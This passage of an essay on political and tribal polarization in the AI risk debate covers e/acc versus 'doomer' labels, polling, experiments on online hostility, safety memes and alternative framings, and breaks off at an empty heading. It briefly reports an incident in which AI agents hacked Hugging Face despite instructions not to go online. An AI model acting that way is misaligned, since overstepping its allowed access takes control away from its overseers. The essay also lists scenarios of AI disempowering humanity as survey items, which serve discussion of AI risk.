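Opinions about AI could also become sorted by political party. The AI researchers Critch and Krueger (2020) warned of this in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, two years before e/acc existed. They listed several ways society might lose its ability to discuss existential risk from AI. People might raise so many false alarms that nobody listened, or might associate the subject with science fiction. The subject might also become politicized, with arguments on each side tightly linked to political ideologies. They gave the example of climate change, where Americans' beliefs correlate strongly with their party.

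They also worried that AI researchers might not feel comfortable saying what they thought, and wanted someone to check. They cite research suggesting that climate scientists may understate risks to avoid looking alarmist. An ordinary opinion survey could miss this kind of self-censorship, because a researcher who gives a 20 percent chance of catastrophe on an anonymous form might not say so on X, where people would call her a doomer.

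Six years later, views on the pace of AI were linked to party, but fairly weakly. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults, 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace was right and 8 percent thought it was too slow (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Seventy-six percent of Democrats thought AI was developing too quickly, compared with 54 percent of Republicans.

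A gap of 22 points doesn't help much in predicting an individual's views. In a group with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, someone who guessed that everyone who answered "too quickly" was a Democrat and everyone else was a Republican would be right about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

Majorities of both parties also took the same side of the question. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control and to protect workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that the parties differed more on other priorities. Republicans cared more about economic growth and competing with countries like China, and Democrats cared more about the environment. These are the usual differences between the parties, so the debate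 on tech Twitter isn't needed to explain them.

Neither party had a clear lead in public trust on AI, either. AP-NORC found that 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither. That may not last. President Trump was publicly resisting a slowdown at the time, and 67 percent of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI, so some people may have been answering partly based on their opinion of him. A single poll can't show whether the partisan gap is widening.

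The poll also shows that the two-camp framing describes ordinary people poorly. Only 8 percent wanted AI to develop faster, and the 64 percent who thought it was moving too fast weren't all afraid of extinction. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a truck driver in Minnesota who mainly feared losing his job to self-driving trucks, though he also mentioned the *Terminator* films.

### Experiments on hostile words

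The surveys reveal little about dislike, so the best evidence on whether insults divide people comes from experiments on other subjects. Anderson, Brossard and colleagues (2014) used nanotechnology as the subject of their experiment in *The "Nasty Effect"*, partly because most people knew little about it. With a science writer's help, they wrote a balanced news story about the risks and benefits of nanosilver. A representative sample of more than 1,000 Americans read it online with either civil or rude comments underneath.

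The rude comments polarized readers' views of the risks. When comments were rude, how dangerous people thought nanotechnology was depended more on whether they already supported it and how religious they were. According to the researchers, people who meet hostility judge an issue by their existing values instead of the information in front of them. Dominique Brossard called the comments "quite tame" in an interview, WFDD's *Nasty Effect How Comments Color Comprehension*.

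This gives some support to the view that the tone of the AI debate did damage, since existential risk from AI was also new and confusing to most people who came across it in 2023. But the experiment measured views immediately after a single article, and nobody knows how long the effect lasted. It also concerned rudeness in general, so it can't show that camp labels do harm beyond that of ordinary insults.

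The effect may not be very reliable either. A 2020 research report from the University of Zürich, *Gibt es den "Nasty Effect"?* ("Does the 'nasty effect' exist?"), describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with nanotechnology and extend it to nuclear power. The effect appeared only for nuclear power, where it depended on people's existing attitudes. The study divided 162 participants between the two technologies, too few to rule out a modest effect for nanotechnology.

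If the Zürich result is right, though, rude comments do more harm when people already have strong feelings about a technology. Anderson and colleagues had expected familiarity to weaken the effect. AI was unfamiliar to most people in 2022, but more than a billion people were using it by 2026. If Anderson and colleagues were right, the public should have become harder to polarize over those years, but the Zürich result suggests it may have become easier.

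Rudeness can also give people a wrong idea of how divided others are. *Toxic Talk*, an article on how incivility affects trust in the media, cites a finding by Hwang, Kim and Huh that incivility makes people think attitudes in society are more polarized. The same effect could plausibly produce false polarization about AI. Someone who saw only the insults in December 2023 could easily have concluded that nearly everyone in AI wanted either to race ahead or to stop completely, though most of the researchers surveyed two months earlier wanted neither.

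Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) ran a more recent experiment on X itself, described in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* and published in *Science* in 2025. They recruited 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans in the summer of the 2024 presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that could reorder their X feeds without the company's help. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next seven, it altered how many hostile political posts some participants saw, while a control group kept its normal feed.

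The researchers used a language model to check political posts for eight features, including animosity toward the other party, opposition to cooperating with it and support for undemocratic practices. They counted a post as hostile if it had at least four.

The researchers ran two parallel experiments. In one, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, and participants felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party than the control group did on a 100-degree thermometer. In the other, with 529 people, it added about eleven hostile posts a day, and participants felt 2.48 degrees colder than the control group. The researchers calculated that each shift equaled about three years of change in how American partisans feel about each other.

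Those averages are uncertain. The 95 percent confidence intervals run from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first and from 0.17 to 4.79 degrees for the second, so the true effects could be tiny or about twice the averages. People also felt angrier and sadder while scrolling through the more hostile feed, but that difference had disappeared by the final survey. Nobody tested whether the coldness lasted, or whether a year of such posts would have a larger effect than a week of them.

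This may carry over only partly to AI, because American parties are old and powerful identities, and most people who have an opinion about AI don't think of themselves as belonging to either camp. The average X user probably sees too few insults about AI for them to matter. People deeply involved in tech Twitter are a better match, since eleven extra hostile posts a day would not have been many for them during the OpenAI crisis.

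The content matches only in part, since few posts about AI call for political violence or undemocratic practices. But Piccardi and colleagues found that animosity, opposition to cooperation and biased treatment of facts stood out as features that went with colder feelings, and all three have obvious counterparts in the AI debate. This part of the analysis was exploratory, so it's a reason to run the experiment on AI posts but can't replace it.

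The added posts matched each participant's politics, so Democrats saw more attacks on Republicans and Republicans saw more attacks on Democrats. Their own side's contempt for the other party made people colder toward it. If the AI debate works the same way, Matt Parlmer's threat to throw doomers out of polite society did much of its harm among accelerationists who enjoyed it, and safety advocates who mock e/acc are making their own followers more hostile. The rationalist who wanted safety advocates to correct their own side may have been right about where to start.

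### What else could explain the hostility

Several things happened at about the same time as the framing spread, and each could have made the debate nastier without it.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, five months after e/acc launched, and then cut its staff and changed how it moderated and ranked posts. If the platform made the AI debate nastier, arguments there about vaccines or housing should have become nastier too, including among people who had never heard of e/acc. The X experiment makes this explanation more believable, because it shows that the order of posts can affect how people feel about their opponents. But Piccardi and colleagues mention large experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, in which switching people to a chronological feed had no detectable effect on polarization. Changing an algorithm probably affects polarization mainly when it changes how much hostility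 people see.

Money probably explains more of the hostility than the labels do, since people don't need a label to resent a proposal that threatens their investments and careers. Money also makes everyone's motives look suspicious. Alexander lists three popular theories about why AI companies warn of disaster: to achieve regulatory capture, to make their products sound powerful, and to distract from present harms. He thinks all three are false, but someone who believes any of them has a reason to distrust people who talk about extinction, whether or not they work for a company. If money is the main cause, hostility should be strongest among people who have the most to lose from regulation. Comparing investors who own shares in AI companies with investors who don't could test this.

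The charge that extinction risk is a distraction comes from an older quarrel. Researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as biased decisions and surveillance, had complained about the attention given to extinction long before anyone called themselves e/acc. Timnit Gebru is among the best known of these researchers. Their quarrel can explain some of the hostility toward "doomers", but not the hostility from accelerationists, whom Gebru also dislikes. The disagreement wasn't inevitable. In 2020, Critch and Krueger described ethics and existential safety as overlapping fields, arguing that today's problems of fairness and accountability could become matters of survival if AI became powerful enough.

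The OpenAI crisis is the hardest of these causes to separate from the framing, because the public learned of both at the same time. The crisis gave people a real reason to be angry, and OpenAI's employees would have been furious even if the words "doomer" and "e/acc" had never existed. The labels probably affected who else got the blame. Only a handful of directors had voted to dismiss Altman, but Parlmer addressed his threat to "Doomer people", most of whom had nothing to do with OpenAI.

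## Memes made by safety advocates

Safety advocates also had memes, and the best known wasn't aimed at accelerationists. People used these memes to explain a claim about AI, to show which side they were on, or to insult the other side. A meme that explains a claim can reach someone who hasn't picked a side, while one that shows allegiance or insults opponents mostly draws attention to the division between the two camps.

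### The shoggoth

The most successful of these memes is a drawing of a shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's novella *At the Mountains of Madness*, with a smiling mask. In the novella, an ancient race created these shapeless, many-eyed creatures as slaves, and its civilization collapsed because of them. On December 30, 2022, a month after ChatGPT came out, a Twitter user called Tetraspace answered a post about OpenAI's GPT-3 model with a crude drawing of two nearly identical shoggoths. One was labeled "GPT-3", and the other, labeled "GPT-3 + RLHF", had a smiley face.

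In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to give more of the kind the raters prefer. This happens late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from an enormous amount of writing. Tetraspace thought RLHF made the model pleasant to talk to but no less alien. According to *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think*, Tetraspace wanted a recognizable image for something inhuman and incomprehensible.

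The drawing got about 600 likes in two months. Elon Musk posted a version in February 2023 that got 72,000 likes before he deleted it, according to Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*. That May, the *New York Times* ran a story about the meme. Genetic Literacy Project's *What is the Shoggoth?* reposts the story's opening, in which an AI executive with a shoggoth sticker on his laptop calls the shoggoth "the most important meme in A.I."

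In *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, Goujon and Ricci studied 1,271 posts on X that linked shoggoths to AI. They distinguish between using the image to show membership in a community and using it to teach. The first drawing mainly showed membership, since only people who already knew the acronyms could understand it. Then people put shoggoths on stickers, mugs and soft toys, outsiders asked what they meant, and insiders produced clearer versions. One artist labeled the monster's body as the first stage of training, a human face as the second and the smiley as RLHF. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, used that version in a March 2023 thread to explain how developers train language models. The thread got nearly 700,000 views.

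View counts don't show what anyone learned. The drawing also suggests more than the facts about training support. A model's friendly manner is added late in training, but that doesn't mean what came before is monstrous or has goals of its own. In January 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander used the comparison to make a nearly opposite point, that people are also prediction machines whose manners come from training.

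Some people shared the shoggoth image only as a joke, and one popular variant compared the monster to a manipulative girlfriend. But a commenter on Know Your Meme insisted that the meme and its variations were "entirely unironic attempts to communicate what these systems are". In March 2023, Beff Jezos asked, "What if the real shoggoth was the doomers we made along the way?" He could joke about the image because it depicted a machine rather than him. It probably did less to divide people into camps than any other safety meme.

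### "AI notkilleveryoneism"

Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, explains the origin of the term "AI notkilleveryoneism". He is a critic of the AI safety movement, but his account fits what its members say. People worried about extinction first called their subject "AI safety". After others began using that term for smaller problems, such as misinformation and biased algorithms, those worried about extinction switched to "AI alignment", and the same thing happened again. Eliezer Yudkowsky then coined "AI notkilleveryoneism", which others were unlikely to adopt for smaller problems.

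The name was partly a joke, but people used it in earnest. A March 2023 post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website (MIRI, 2023) treats it as another word for alignment.

Some of the people the name was meant for thought it claimed too much. One argued that people shouldn't talk about AI killing "literally everyone" unless they were confident that it would. The name also leaves out futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. It states the central worry more clearly than "AI safety" does, but it also implies that everyone outside the movement favors killing everyone, or at least doesn't mind. That makes it a poor name for anyone who hopes to keep the debate from splitting into two camps.

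The phrase "notkilleveryoneism" survives mainly in the name of an X account, AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes (@AISafetyMemes). AI Safety Info, a website that answers beginners' questions, has an index of memes taken mostly from this account. Announcing the index to effective altruists, plex wrote that memes at their best can "convey key points in a sticky and easily sharable form". The announcement drew no comments, so it is poor evidence that memes spread ideas, but the account was visible enough that Jezos argued with it.

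### Symbols and numbers as badges

Accelerationists put "e/acc" in their profile names, and people who wanted AI development paused began adding the pause symbol, two vertical bars, to theirs. It is unclear who did this first or how many people copied it. The symbol is more precise than "doomer" because it shows what a person wants done about AI without implying a reason. In the earlier example, Ruth, who fears extinction, and Ines, who fears for jobs, could both use it.

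The pause symbol that some safety advocates add to their names online contains no argument, and a thread in which half the names have it and half have the e/acc tag looks like two teams. Of all the memes that safety advocates spread, it copies e/acc most closely, and it reinforces the "e/acc versus doomer" framing more than it weakens it.

A p(doom) figure ought to work better than the labels "e/acc" and "doomer". It can be anything from 0 to 100 percent, so it needn't sort people into two groups, and a person can revise it without changing sides. The term has also spread beyond tech. In 2024 the Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard named its record label p(doom) Records.

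People often give their p(doom) when they introduce themselves. In February 2026 the podcaster Liron Shapira gave a talk to the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week program for people who make online videos about AI. Fellows had to devote 60 percent of their output to AI's effects on society (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). At the talk, each fellow gave a name, a type of content and a p(doom). The answers in the transcript, published in *Why I Started Doom Debates & How to Succeed in AI Risk Communications* (Shapira, 2026), ranged from about 10 percent to 80 percent. One fellow admitted that he hadn't thought about it deeply enough to have a number, and Shapira replied, "you should get one today." Another put hers between 10 and 30 percent, but added that "shooting higher is better".

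A third fellow gave 25 to 30 percent, then guessed that she would be at about 45 if she could hear what AI companies said in private. These answers are inconsistent, because a probability has to equal the average of where a person expects new evidence to leave them. If she is sure that the private conversations would take her to 45 percent, her estimate should already be 45. If she thinks they are equally likely to take her to 45 or leave her at 25, it should be 35. Hardly anyone does this arithmetic in conversation, and it would be unfair to blame her for not doing it, but her answers suggest that such figures often reflect a mood more than a forecast.

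A single number also doesn't show how someone arrived at it. Geoffrey Hinton has given a figure of more than 50 percent based on his own reasoning, and one of 10 to 20 percent after considering other people's views. He looks like a committed doomer or a moderately worried scientist depending on which figure people quote.

### Doom Debates

Shapira has done more than anyone to reclaim the word "doomer". He had argued with accelerationists on Twitter and led chants at protests before he started his show, *Doom Debates*, in mid-2024. He told the fellows that he was tired of hearing people like Marc Andreessen dismiss the danger on podcasts while the host nodded along. With his own show, he said, "The doomers are getting a voice." The show has a dog mascot and a theme song in which robots sing "What's your P(Doom)?" Shapira made that question his slogan even though he knew that some people used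 it to make fun of doomers.

Shapira wants the show to raise awareness of existential risk and improve the debate about it. By early 2026, he said, it had 150,000 YouTube subscribers, 96 percent of its audience was male, and each video got about 2,000 hours of viewing. That equals 2,000 people watching for an hour each, so most subscribers weren't watching most episodes. He thought the show was about 1 percent of the way to where it needed to be.

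The title of Shapira's show uses his opponents' name for his side, but the format is better. Guests have included people who disagree with him, such as the economist Robin Hanson and Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy at the White House. Shapira asks them why their p(doom) isn't at least 50 percent, like his. Viewers who watch several episodes will find that people have different reasons for not being "doomers".

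Shapira isn't a neutral host of *Doom Debates*. In *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?* (2026), he hopes for a world where everyone is expected to have a thoughtful position on extinction risk, "ideally one that doesn't dismiss it as meaningless or <1% chance". He would also find it awkward to lower his own estimate very far, because a studio, a producer and donors all depend on a show about doom. He does admit that this estimate is rough, and told the fellows that they could use the whole range from 10 to 90 percent.

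### Training influencers

By 2026 some safety advocates had concluded that they were bad at making memes and should train people who were better. In July nearly 60 content creators moved into a Berkeley conference center for a month-long bootcamp called Plz Don't Kill Us, which Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us* describes in detail. The creators lived there rent-free and had to post a short video every day or leave. The organizers were Ronny Fernandez and Aella, a writer and sex worker with a large following, and MIRI paid part of the cost. According to *Why I'm Teaching TikTokers About Existential Risk*, an essay by one of the organizers, the idea came from Aella's low opinion of how a more conventional safety organization presented itself.

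The organizers told fellows that they didn't have to mention AI, hoping that some would build trusting audiences they could talk to about AI later. One organizer wanted more views per dollar than advertising would have bought. Most fellows never went viral. One who did, a science communicator named Avisha NessAiver, got more than six million views for a video correcting false claims about how much water data centers use. Someone who thought in terms of two camps would not have expected a safety bootcamp to produce a popular defense of the AI industry, even on one point.

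Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the fellows' videos without seeing one that argued against taking existential risk seriously, though Fernandez said he would have encouraged that. Fellows also made posters for a protest in San Francisco. On one, they demanded "our glorious transhumanist future back", which counters the assumption that a "decel" must dislike technology.

Accelerationists reacted angrily when applications opened. Clarke's *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic* quotes Andreessen calling AI doomerism "a Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money". Guillaume Verdon, the man behind Beff Jezos, complained that "memetic warfare is reaching all time highs" and called the program evil. Three years earlier, he had proudly described e/acc as a memetic weapon. Andreessen's venture capital firm had also just finished an eight-week bootcamp for content creators.

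The accusation that the program was manufacturing a grassroots movement had some merit. When Transformer asked one fellow about it, he agreed that it "does fit the technical definition". But if paying people to make videos discredits a cause, that applies to both sides of the debate.

### Attacks on e/acc

Safety advocates also attacked e/acc directly. In 2023 an effective altruist asked others for the best critiques of the movement, preferably "intellectual & morally serious" ones. Some replies were serious, but others, such as "Wait, I thought e/acc was ironic", were closer to insults.

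Several people called e/acc a kind of cult. One critic, who had listened to Beff Jezos on Twitter Spaces, concluded that Jezos and some of his allies in effect worshipped entropy, while conceding that they would sincerely deny worshipping anything. In the critic's account, they believed that the universe's purpose was to increase entropy as fast as possible and that people should therefore help. He wrote that when someone raised the usual objection, that physics can't show what is good, they changed the subject and argued that resisting the universe was pointless because it would win.

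None of this is much evidence of a cult, which usually has leaders who control their members' lives. Critics of the safety movement make the same accusation against it. Landau-Taylor compares its rank and file to early Christians who expected the Second Coming in their lifetimes. He adds that such comparisons don't show whether the belief is true.

The same critic also argued that e/acc presented itself as strong, brave and masculine but advised people to give in to forces too powerful to fight, which made at least Jezos's version "weak and cowardly and definitely not masculine". He said he had hesitated to write this because readers might find it "overly harsh/uncharitable", but went ahead because he thought e/acc ran mostly on "vibes" and it seemed important to check its image against reality. Another participant agreed, and said that accelerationists liked to portray safety advocates as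 effeminate and neurotic while being eager to submit to AI themselves.

He had a point, since celebrating human ambition is hard to reconcile with claiming that nobody can steer the outcome. But he could have made it without calling anyone unmanly. The insult was also an odd choice if he objected to accelerationists' macho style, because it accepts their idea that the manlier side deserves to win. His hesitation suggests that he knew his readers expected better.

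Others in the discussion would have preferred to ignore e/acc because they thought its arguments were unusually bad and it had little power. One person replied that the head of the software company Notion and the president of Y Combinator had already adopted the label. This person thought that ignoring the movement might slow its growth but would also leave potential recruits without a good counterargument.

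The charge that e/acc favors human extinction is aimed mainly at Jezos. One of Clarke's readers said, "Jezos doesn't care if we get killed if it maximizes entropy." Accelerationists reply that critics have misread their founder's views on consciousness. In his 2022 statement of principles, Jezos wrote about carrying the light of consciousness to the stars in non-biological form. They take this to mean that he wants minds to flourish and spread, so a universe of efficient but unconscious machines would be a failure by his standards too. In a later debate with the safety advocate Connor Leahy, he briefly conceded that energy and growth weren't the only things he valued for their own sake.

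The reply answers the claim that Jezos cares only about entropy. It is less effective against the charge that he is indifferent to human beings, because a galaxy full of conscious machines and no people would satisfy everything it attributes to him. To settle the matter, he would have to say whether he would consider that a loss.

Clarke makes a milder accusation that covers more people. He argues that any technology as powerful as accelerationists expect AI to be will kill a great many people, as gunpowder and ships did, even if it turns out well. Cheering it on with little thought for the consequences therefore comes across to him as "a little psychopathic". He would still choose the accelerationists over the doomers "every time", because he thinks slowing AI may cause more deaths in the long run. His criticism is useful evidence because he would side with the people he criticizes. But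 he is describing how accelerationists come across, and people can sound callous while supporting a policy that saves lives.

### The argument over manner

Safety advocates disagreed about whether to fight like this at all. Much of the early criticism concerned Leahy, an AI researcher who has put his p(doom) above 90 percent and who debates aggressively. One rationalist disliked his "culture war-esque public persona" and doubted that it would help. The writer pointed out that Yudkowsky's manner in the 2000s had left about a dozen people who spent far too much time hating him, while few people online bothered to attack Nick Bostrom. The comparison is suggestive, but Bostrom's position as an Oxford professor may have protected him more than his manners did. Someone else wanted the movement to put forward only its most polished and unflappable speakers, and thought that even they might fail.

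Other safety advocates think politeness is not essential. One valued LessWrong's careful norms but wrote that sometimes "you have to shame people" to get what you want in the world. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, does this openly. *The moral critic of the AI industry*, an interview with her, describes a man who wrote a long, anguished post explaining why he had decided to work at an AI company. He believed the technology had a significant chance of destroying humanity's future. Elmore called his post "grade A cope". The interviewer found her bluntness clarifying because it made him ask whether he had been too forgiving.

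*Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* (2026) makes the fullest argument for restraint. It defines promoting enmity as drawing attention to hostility in a way that makes more hostility likely. Telling a leader on social media that another leader wants to destroy him promotes far more enmity than privately telling a colleague that the two hate each other. The post's main example is a message in which Yudkowsky warned Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, that the heads of AI companies would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could. The post argues that people who expect to be destroyed are less likely to seek a deal, and that the world is more dangerous when governments and AI companies won't make deals.

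Several readers disagreed. One argued that hostility is often one-sided, and that a group under threat does badly if it keeps treating the other side as a friend. Another thought that returning the hostility could give the stronger party a reason to negotiate. A third said that anyone who won't call people enemies for doing "the thing that kills everyone" will not convince others of the danger.

The last of these is the hardest to answer, because calm people do seem less alarmed. But people can show alarm in other ways, such as leaving a well-paid job or supporting a policy that requires some sacrifice, and these don't depend on the other side being wicked. One reader also warned that calling AI researchers evil drives them away, and they are among the people the movement most needs to persuade.

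The argument about tone became more urgent after an attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026. People in the safety movement condemned the attack, while some members of the public who disliked AI celebrated it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into politics. If so, polite memes could have contributed as much as rude ones, since a calm explanation that everyone is about to die can also drive someone to desperation.

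In the discussion of enmity, one participant suggested telling people that they are doing something terrible without telling them that they are terrible people. Someone who comes to believe they are a terrible person may see no point in behaving better, and others may stop trying to reason with them. By that standard, Elmore's "cope" is harsh but acceptable, because she was judging what the man had written. Calling accelerationists cowards or calling someone a decel is unacceptable, because it judges the person.

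## Attempts to refuse the two-camp framing

From 2023 on, some people who disliked the fight between e/acc and the doomers stayed out of it and tried to replace the two camps with something more accurate. Their alternatives included a list of questions, a third side and positions of their own, and several of these became labels too.

### Asking for probabilities instead of labels

In 2023 an employee of an alignment research organization complained that people discussing AI on Twitter mainly wanted to know whether a person belonged to "the Rightthink Tribe, or the Wrongthink Tribe". The proposed remedy was a chart called AI Views Snapshots, on which people give a probability for each of twelve statements. They can also mark which other answers a reasonable and informed person might give, which shows how much disagreement they respect.

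Most of the statements are about "STEM+ AI", meaning AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. They cover:

- whether STEM+ AI is physically impossible, and whether it will exist by 2035 or by 2100
- whether AIs will be able to disempower humanity within ten years of its arrival, whether they will do so, and whether the first such AI will do it within three months
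- whether people could in principle build vastly superhuman AIs that reliably produce very good outcomes, and whether researchers will solve enough of the alignment problem in time
- whether governments will handle the risk reasonably, and whether technical research does more than policy work to prevent catastrophes
- whether it would be an unprecedentedly huge tragedy never to build STEM+ AI
- whether the future would go about as well if AI wiped out humanity and colonized the universe itself.

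The last two items on the chart let anyone respond with a number to accusations the camps make against each other. Accelerationists suspect safety advocates of ignoring what the world would lose without advanced AI, and safety advocates suspect Beff Jezos of not caring whether humans survive.

One reader's answers show that a low p(doom) does not make someone an accelerationist. The reader gave a less than 1 percent chance that AIs would disempower humanity within ten years, and an over 99 percent chance that researchers would solve enough of the alignment problem. Judged by p(doom), that is close to Marc Andreessen's position. But the reader gave at most a 40 percent chance, and possibly far less, that never building STEM+ AI would be a huge tragedy, at least leaving aside the very long term. The reader also worried that companies might control powerful AI so well that they would no longer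 have any reason to keep other people alive or treat them decently, a danger the chart barely covers.

A government minister from Taiwan filled in the chart too. Another participant read the minister's answers and said their biggest disagreement was about alignment and governments. The minister replied that policymakers and AI companies were already coordinating more, and that the pandemic had shown how fast governments can act once a specific harm appears. The other participant agreed that governments were waking up but doubted that they would do it in time. Neither changed their mind, but within a few messages they narrowed their disagreement to how quickly governments would react.

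Using numbers didn't prevent every misunderstanding. The minister thought STEM+ AI would almost certainly exist by 2035 but gave it only a 1 percent chance of existing by 2100. This looked like a contradiction, but the minister expected human scientists to improve so much that AI would no longer be better than the best of them.

The statement about AI wiping out humanity was ambiguous in a different way. Suppose someone believes that an AI-only future has a 1 percent chance of being great, that a human future has a 40 percent chance, and that each is otherwise mediocre. They might answer 1 percent, thinking of the chance that the AI future is great. But the AI future would also do at least as well as the human one whenever the human one was mediocre. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance that it does at least as well is 60 percent plus 1 percent of 40 percent, or 60.4 percent.

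Tetraspace, who had drawn the first AI shoggoth, made a web version of the chart, and someone else built a spreadsheet for comparing people's answers. A copy of the announcement posted on an effective altruism forum got no comments. Filling in twelve probabilities is much more work than choosing a label, and the answers are too long to put in a display name.

### Adding more sides

Another proposal from 2023 kept the labels and added one. In *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, the writer explains the confusion by saying that the debate has three sides, while people are used to issues like abortion that have roughly two. "Doomers" fear that AI will end the world, and "boosters" fear that panic and overregulation will stop it from saving the world. "Realists" worry mostly about what powerful people will do with it. On each big question, two of the groups agree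 against the other one:

| | Doomers | Boosters | Realists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does AI pose serious risks that boosters play down? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Should extinction be a big worry now? | Yes | No | No |
| Could something like AGI arrive within a few years? | Yes | Yes | No |

The writer used this to make sense of the 2023 Munk Debate, part of a Canadian series of public debates. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, while Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. The writer found both LeCun and Mitchell persuasive, but their arguments didn't fit together. LeCun, a booster, thought AI would do enormous good and that engineers would solve its problems along the way. Mitchell, a realist, doubted that AI could threaten humanity's existence in the near term and cared more about lost jobs and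 disinformation.

The writer expected that Mitchell would have sided with Bengio and Tegmark against LeCun if the organizers had asked whether too much regulation was a bigger danger than too little. A viewer who assumed there were only two camps could easily have taken her for an accelerationist and misjudged what she wanted governments to do.

Readers objected that real people don't fit three groups much better than two. Bengio worries about extinction and also about who will hold power over AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind fit none of the groups, since they spoke publicly about existential risk while building the technology as fast as they could. The writer accepted much of this and said that the groups should describe positions instead of people. Even Mitchell had said in an interview that existential risk was possible, though a lower priority. Readers also complained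 that "realist" flatters the people it describes. The writer had wanted a short word that nobody would mind being called, and couldn't find a better one.

The realists are an odd group that includes Timnit Gebru, who worries about big technology companies, and the commentators Klon Kitchen and Michael Lind, who worry about foreign enemies of the United States, especially China. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) separates them by dividing the debate into "doomsayers", "reformers" who fight injustices that AI already causes, and "warriors" who talk about national security and competition. It has no separate faction for accelerationists and places Reid Hoffman's call to speed up technology with the warriors.

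Two accounts from the same year describe three sides, but not the same three. How many sides someone counts depends on which disagreements they think are important. Counting more than two doesn't make them neutral, either. The Schneier essay openly agrees with the reformers and calls the doomsayers' bet on the future "misguided".

### The charge that both camps hide present harms

Many of the reformers don't want to be a third side in this argument because they think the argument is the problem. Molly White made this case in her newsletter, Citation Needed, after the OpenAI crisis, pointing out that effective altruists and effective accelerationists both assume extremely powerful AI is coming soon. If AI might soon turn everyone into paperclips or cure every disease, underpaid workers, biased algorithms and the rights of artists can seem like minor issues. She called this "incredibly convenient"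 for people who stood to profit from AI.

The same complaint returned in September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026), Natasha Lennard found the timing suspicious, since opposition to data centers was growing and schools were starting to ban AI from classrooms. She didn't claim to know whether the executives believed their warnings, but she thought that talk of extinction helped them avoid discussing known harms either way. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), published in Jacobin, adds the familiar charge that such warnings make AI sound worth an enormous investment.

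The distraction charge is right only if people who hear about extinction give less attention to present harms than they otherwise would. Lennard's own examples are some evidence against this, because the movements against data centers and classroom AI grew during years when warnings about extinction were often in the news. She could reply that they would have grown faster without the warnings, and nobody can rule that out from two examples. A researcher could check whether newspapers published less about bias or working conditions in the weeks after a big story about extinction.

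White's point about the shared assumption is stronger, because doomers and accelerationists do mostly agree that AGI could come soon. But both camps may hold this assumption because it is convenient or because it is true, and White does little to show that it is false.

Writers on the left also disagreed with each other. Two days after Seymour's article appeared, the left-wing site Portside republished *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026), from the same magazine. The article challenged the idea that warnings about AI risk are "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates what a technology can do and so helps to sell it. Like Amodei, Leigh Phillips pointed to an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face despite instructions not to go online.

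Phillips also cited a bill planned by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban the development of superintelligent AI. It is hard to see that bill as part of a sales pitch. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) told readers of The Nation to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. The headline also labeled the other side "AI risk deniers."

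### Unbundling opinions

In *Views on AI aren't binary* (2024), Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas tried to ease the dispute between people who study present harms and people who fear uncontrollable AI. Accelerationists aren't one of their two groups, but the paper's reasoning applies just as well to e/acc and doomers.

Their main worry is sorting, which the political scientists and conflict scholars they cite consider a risk factor for destructive conflict, because bundled opinions make people easier to stereotype. When opinions aren't bundled, there are more "surprising validators", people known for agreeing with one side who support the other on some point. They can help each side understand the other. In the earlier example of 100 people, sorting cut the number with mixed answers, and so the number of possible surprising validators, from 50 to 10.

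According to the three writers, low sorting also protects minorities. If people's opinions on one question don't predict their opinions on another, the majority on any question will probably include some people from the minority on any other, and it is harder to ignore people who agree with you on other questions.

Some critics of the two-camp framing want individuals to help prevent polarization, starting with the words they use. Calling bias a "near term" problem can imply that those who study it are short-sighted, and is inaccurate because bias will be around for a long time. "Long term" makes people who worry about extinction sound farsighted, though the harm they fear could come within ten years. Using "safety" only for extinction risk suggests that someone harmed by a biased police algorithm isn't in danger. "Ethics" is also a poor name for one side, since the belief that people should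 protect distant future generations is an ethical belief too.

Bristow and colleagues capitalize "Ethics" and "Alignment" when they mean the stereotypes. They advise readers in a hurry to skip the description of the stereotypes and go straight to the part that debunks them, which includes a list of things the two groups agree on. Both think technology companies usually don't take responsibility seriously, and both support many of the same policies.

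These habits are sensible, but they can only help so much if the opinions are bundled together for good reason. Bristow and colleagues suggest that the conflict stems partly from disagreement about how likely uncontrollable AI is. Someone who thinks it is nearly impossible has good reason to object to spending money on preventing it, and may well wonder whether the people raising the alarm are sincere. More careful language might make that person more polite without changing these opinions.

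### Positions between the camps

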